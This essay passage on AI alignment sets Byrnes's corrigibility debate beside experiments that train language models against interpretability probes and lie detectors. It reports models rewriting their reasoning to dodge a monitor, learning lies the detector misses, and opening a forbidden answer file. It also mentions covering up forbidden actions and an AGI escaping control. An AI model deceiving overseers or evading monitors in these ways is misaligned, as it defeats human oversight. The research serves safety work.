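He judges motives by whether anyone could build them into an AGI, whether that AGI would quickly help protect the world from rogue superintelligence, and whether people would accept the plan. The pessimist thinks a corrigible assistant would do little to protect the world, because it helps people with whatever they were already doing, and few of them are working on protection from rogue superintelligence. It is also hard to make an AGI corrigible without making it flatter people, even if it takes pride in being helpful.

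The optimist replies that a flattering AGI could still do useful work if people could check the results. He also thinks corrigibility is safer, because a truth-seeking AGI could probably convince people of anything, including its mistakes. The pessimist knows of no checkable task that would protect the world, and says that a mistake in building either kind of AGI would be fatal. Some researchers hope that a roughly corrigible AGI would help its makers correct it until it was fully corrigible. The pessimist calls this wishful thinking, and Byrnes sides with him on the overall ranking.

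The ranking depends on Byrnes's assumption that other groups would build brain-like AGI within a year or two of the first, and perhaps within months. Someone who doubts this has less reason to reject an AGI for being merely obedient. The programmer wants only a robot that stops when she tells it to, so she can set aside the objection about protecting the world, but she still has to address the objection about flattery.

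A truth-seeking AGI would also need to defer to its makers. It has to care about the future to do its job, and Byrnes warns that if it cares too much, it will escape control and act on its own conclusions. Its makers would then need it to accept an order to stop just when it was most certain they were wrong.

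## Experiments that use a model's internals as a training signal

Probes are a working counterpart to the programmer's readout in today's language models. A probe reads a model's activations, the numbers its artificial neurons produce as it processes text. Researchers mostly use probes to study and monitor models, but in 2025 and 2026 a few teams also used them in training, which comes close to the reward for thoughts that Byrnes has in mind.

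### From a probe to a reward

*God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an introduction on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains the simplest kind of probe using a model with three neurons. A researcher gives the model many texts about cats and averages its activations to get a direction, such as [0.8, 0, 0.35]. To check a new text for cats, she multiplies each activation by the matching number in the direction and adds the results. Activations of [0.6, 0.1, 0.3] score about 0.59 and activations of [0.1, 0.9, 0.05] score about 0.10, so the first text is more likely to involve cats.

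In practice, researchers usually fit the direction to labeled examples:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w gives each one a weight, and b is a constant. The function σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1, so p can serve as a probability. Apart from σ and b, this is the formula for Byrnes's short-term predictor. It has the same weakness, which is that the label may not match what the readout responds to. The introduction describes features that researchers had labeled "God" but that could activate on any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or even unrelated text.

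Suppose p is the estimated probability that a model is lying. A developer can put it into the reward or into the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce:

reward = task score − λ · p

loss = task loss + λ · p

The constant λ sets how much the probe counts. The two formulas look alike but train the model differently. When p is in the reward, it is only a number attached to a finished answer, and reinforcement learning makes answers with a high total reward more likely. When p is in the loss, the training algorithm works backward through the probe and calculates how to change each of the model's weights to lower p. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026) argues that putting p in the loss will fail, because changing what the probe reads is much easier than changing a complicated behavior.

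### The objection and the replies

Yudkowsky warned that training against a detector of bad thoughts also selects for bad thoughts the detector misses. His warning applies to both formulas. In 2025, Mowshowitz turned it into a rule that developers should train a model only on its outputs, and use techniques that reveal how it produced them only for checking.

Some evidence supports the warning. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) cites an experiment in which Bowen Baker and colleagues penalized a model when a monitor detected a plan to cheat in its written reasoning. The reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor.

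But training only on outputs has the problem that Byrnes sees in behaviorist rewards, because a deceptive model can also produce answers that look good. Any training signal is a stand-in for what the developer wants, so which signal goes wrong first is partly an empirical question.

*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* argues more specifically for using a probe in the reward. Suppose a model gives 32 answers and cheats on half of them, and the probe catches 95 percent of the cheating without flagging any honest answers. On average, 16 honest answers and 0.8 dishonest ones pass the probe. About 95 percent of the answers that training reinforces are therefore honest, so the model should become honest much faster than it learns to get past the probe.

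This argument is convincing for the start of training. Later, it matters whether dishonest answers that get past the probe also earn a higher task score. If they do, each round of training might multiply them by 1.5 relative to honest answers, and they would outnumber the honest answers after eight rounds if the probe kept missing them. According to the post itself, the argument also probably fails against a superintelligence that is trying to subvert the probe.

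One commenter pointed out that keeping T out of training does not prevent selection either. Suppose a company uses its detector only as a test, scraps every model that fails, and keeps making new ones until one passes. Let p_c be the chance that a new model is misaligned and gets caught, and p_u the chance that it is misaligned and does not. The chance that the model the company keeps is misaligned is:

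p_u / (1 − p_c)

If p_c is 40 percent and p_u is 10 percent, this comes to about 17 percent, so by this measure training on the detector is worth doing if it produces an undetectably misaligned model less often than that. The post's author objected that a real model is rarely just aligned or misaligned, since it may behave well sometimes and badly at other times. That is true, but the commenter's main point still holds, because repeated testing also selects for whatever the test misses.

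A company could avoid much of this by finding out why a model failed before training another. A second commenter suggested monitoring a probe that detects cheating during training and stopping when its score rises. The developers would then find and fix the tasks that had rewarded cheating, and restart training from a point before the problem began. Cheating that the probe missed could still survive, but training would never have rewarded the model for evading the probe.

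*Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by the interpretability startup Goodfire, proposes training a model with one set of techniques and testing it with another. That would answer Mowshowitz only if the second set still worked after training with the first.

### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

Goodfire tried a probe-based reward on hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, and about 20,000 questions on subjects such as law, biology and history. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked the claims in Gemma's answers with a web search. The researchers then trained probes to predict Gemini's verdicts from Gemma's activations.

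When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to maintain it, retract it or correct it. Other probes scored the retractions and corrections. The reward was this score multiplied by ratings for legibility and for staying on topic.

The resulting system made 58 percent fewer false claims than the original Gemma, but only 10 of those 58 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims by itself. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of its answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The system also generated 32 candidate corrections for each flagged claim and used the probes to choose among them. The untrained Gemma made roughly 31 percent fewer false claims when it had the same monitor and its own corrections were inserted.

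Prasad and colleagues found little sign that the model had gamed the reward. The model made about 63 checkable claims per answer both before and after training, so it had not become vaguer. Its scores on standard benchmarks barely changed, and the reward probes worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's.

The experiment gives a good reason to look inside a model. Prasad and colleagues also had Gemma grade its own corrections from 1 to 10. With 256 candidates, selecting by probe gave a good result nearly 15 percentage points more often than selecting by Gemma's grades. The activations therefore contained information about the corrections that was missing from its grades. Scoring the first 300 training steps with probes cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search.

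Deference would be harder to train this way than factual accuracy, because a web search can settle whether a claim is true, but no comparable check exists for whether a robot has accepted an order. Gemma also had little to gain from false claims, whereas the robot gets reward for sorting parts after it has been told to stop. Gemini judged the final results with much the same prompts and tools that had produced the probes' labels, so the evaluation could share the probes' mistakes. Prasad and colleagues did check many labels by hand. They accept that more training might still teach a model to evade the probes.

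### Training with an imperfect lie detector

Cundy and Gleave, of the research organization FAR.AI, gave their models an incentive to lie. They built a dataset of 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful reply and a deceptive one. In one example, an entertainment app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful reply admits the problem, while the deceptive one says everything is normal.

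The lie detector was a probe that read a middle layer of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5 percent of the examples and used it to help label the rest. Their simulated labelers valued the truth at 1, a detected lie at −1, and an undetected lie at 2, so they preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73 percent of the time. The robot faced a similar choice between stopping and pretending to stop.

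The models learned from these labels in one of two ways. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, uses only the fixed pairs of replies. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, has the model write several replies of its own to each question and reinforces those that a reward model, trained on the labels, scores highest. Three of the trained models came out like this:

| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labeling | Replies that were lies after training |
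|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the share of lies jumped above 85 percent once the detector caught fewer than about three-quarters of them. These models had learned to tell lies that the detector mostly missed. With DPO, the share rose gradually and stayed below 25 percent for realistic detectors.

The jump comes at a surprisingly high level of accuracy. If the detector catches a fraction t of lies, a model that lies without regard to the detector earns on average:

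2 · (1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

This is less than the 1 it would earn for telling the truth whenever t is above a third. At 57 percent, such a model would earn only 0.29 by lying, so it would earn more by being honest. The GRPO model lied anyway because it had found lies with a much lower risk than average. The robot's planner had the same advantage.

Staying close to the starting model also made a difference. GRPO maximizes:

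J = R − β · D

R is the reward, D measures how far the model's replies have moved from a reference model's, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. With a detector that caught about 70 percent of lies, deception fell toward zero as β rose, but about 90 percent of replies were undetected lies when β was below 0.05. β mattered much less when the detector caught about 90 percent of lies.

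Models therefore tended to be honest when the detector was accurate, exploration was limited, and training kept them close to an honest starting model. A better reward model generally made them less honest, since it gave GRPO more precise information about which lies would be rewarded. Cundy and Gleave saw no clear trend with size among models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They recommend using a detector that catches more than 90 percent of lies, along with a separate monitor that plays no part in the labeling. They also found that the detector still scored many of the deceptive model's lies as more suspicious than honest replies, so a stricter threshold would have caught more lies but raised more false alarms.

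A brain-like AGI would meet few of these conditions. It explores by design, and it learns from a random start, so there is no honest earlier version to keep it close to. The remaining condition is an accurate detector, and for deference that accuracy depends on labels the programmer does not know how to get.

### An order not to look

A more recent Goodfire experiment comes closer to the programmer's problem, because the models could earn reward by disobeying an instruction. Booth's TIME article, *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, describes a paper that the company released on November 5, 2026. The researchers gave models math puzzles and a file with the answers, and told them not to open the file. Ordinary training, which rewarded success, taught the models to open it almost every time.

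Goodfire then used a probe to penalize cheating during training, and reports that this sharply reduces models' tendency to cheat. In early tests, it could also make models less likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. The models were about 1/300th the size of the largest current systems. Thomas Fel, one of the paper's authors, expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly, which would make the probes more accurate. But a larger model would probably also be better at finding whatever the probes still missed.

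### Which weights the signal changes

In a language model, the same weights store knowledge and shape behavior, and training on a reward usually changes all the weights. Training on a reward based on a probe can therefore change the representation that the probe reads. Byrnes's design is supposed to prevent this by letting reward adjust desires but not beliefs.

Prasad and colleagues protected their reward probes in another way, by running them during training on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the trained model's text. Training could not change the activations this copy produced for a given text. Goodfire reports that simple versions of training against a probe teach a model to fool it, but that this arrangement held up over billions of tokens (short pieces of text) of reinforcement learning.

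However, a frozen copy receives only the trained model's text, so two models that wrote the same correction for different reasons would earn the same reward. In the terms used for the robot, this is a behaviorist reward with an unusually sensitive grader. Cundy and Gleave's detector also read the original model's activations, so freezing a detector does not by itself guarantee honesty.

*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* cites an experiment that used a probe to reward a model, without running the probe on a frozen copy. This greatly reduced cheating. It also made the probe slightly less accurate, as Yudkowsky's objection predicts, but the loss was small compared with the gain. The post ranks four arrangements from worst to best: putting the probe in the loss, putting it in the reward, running it on a frozen copy, and separating beliefs from desires as Byrnes proposes. The author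 expects the last to be very hard to achieve in a language model.

A commenter on *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* proposed recalculating the probe throughout training so that it would keep tracking a concept if its representation changed. The commenter acknowledged that the model might then represent the concept in a form no simple probe can read. This is another version of the updating dilemma, because a fixed probe can go out of date, while recalculating it creates pressure to change the representation itself.

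### Whether gradient routing could test the separation

Nobody has to wait for a brain-like AGI to test whether separating beliefs from desires protects a readout. Gradient routing is a training method that lets chosen data or rewards change only chosen parts of a network. In its simplest form, the update for each weight is:

Δθᵢ = −η · mᵢ · gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the gradient, which shows how the loss changes with weight θᵢ, and η is the learning rate. The mask mᵢ is 1 if the weight may change and 0 otherwise. To imitate Byrnes's design, a developer would set mᵢ to 0 for every weight that stores beliefs whenever an update came from the probe-based reward.

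The commenter who suggested this asked whether developers would have to build the division into a model from the start of training or could find it afterward, and whether training would still work against the probe indirectly. Goodfire's experience makes the second worry reasonable. A model trained on math solutions written in pirate speak learns both the math and the pirate speak. Goodfire says that simply removing the pirate-speak directions from the gradient fails because the model learns the style another way, though some other algorithms work.

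One test would let the layers up to the one the probe reads keep learning to predict text, while the reward changed only the later layers. This would be more informative than freezing the earlier layers, because the probe would then score any text just as it would on a frozen copy of the model, which would add little to what Goodfire has done. If the probe stayed accurate in this model but got worse in a second model where the reward changed every layer, that would be good evidence for Byrnes's claim, though it would not show that the later layers hold desires and the earlier ones beliefs. The reward could also influence the earlier layers indirectly, by changing what the model writes and then learns from.

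### Monitoring with tools that are not yet reliable

In the most recent assessment, *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain models completely and toward safety work that could have an effect within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that written reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide to what models are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

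Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. It also uses interpretability to investigate why models misbehaved, for example by attacking real computer systems or trying to cover up forbidden actions. But Lindsey does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

This strengthens Mowshowitz's side of the argument, because the less a developer can learn from a model's written reasoning, the more important it is not to spoil the other way of checking the model. It is also a reason for caution about building a reward on such a tool, because training reinforces whatever the readout misses. A readout used only for monitoring has to handle just the mistakes that come up in ordinary use.
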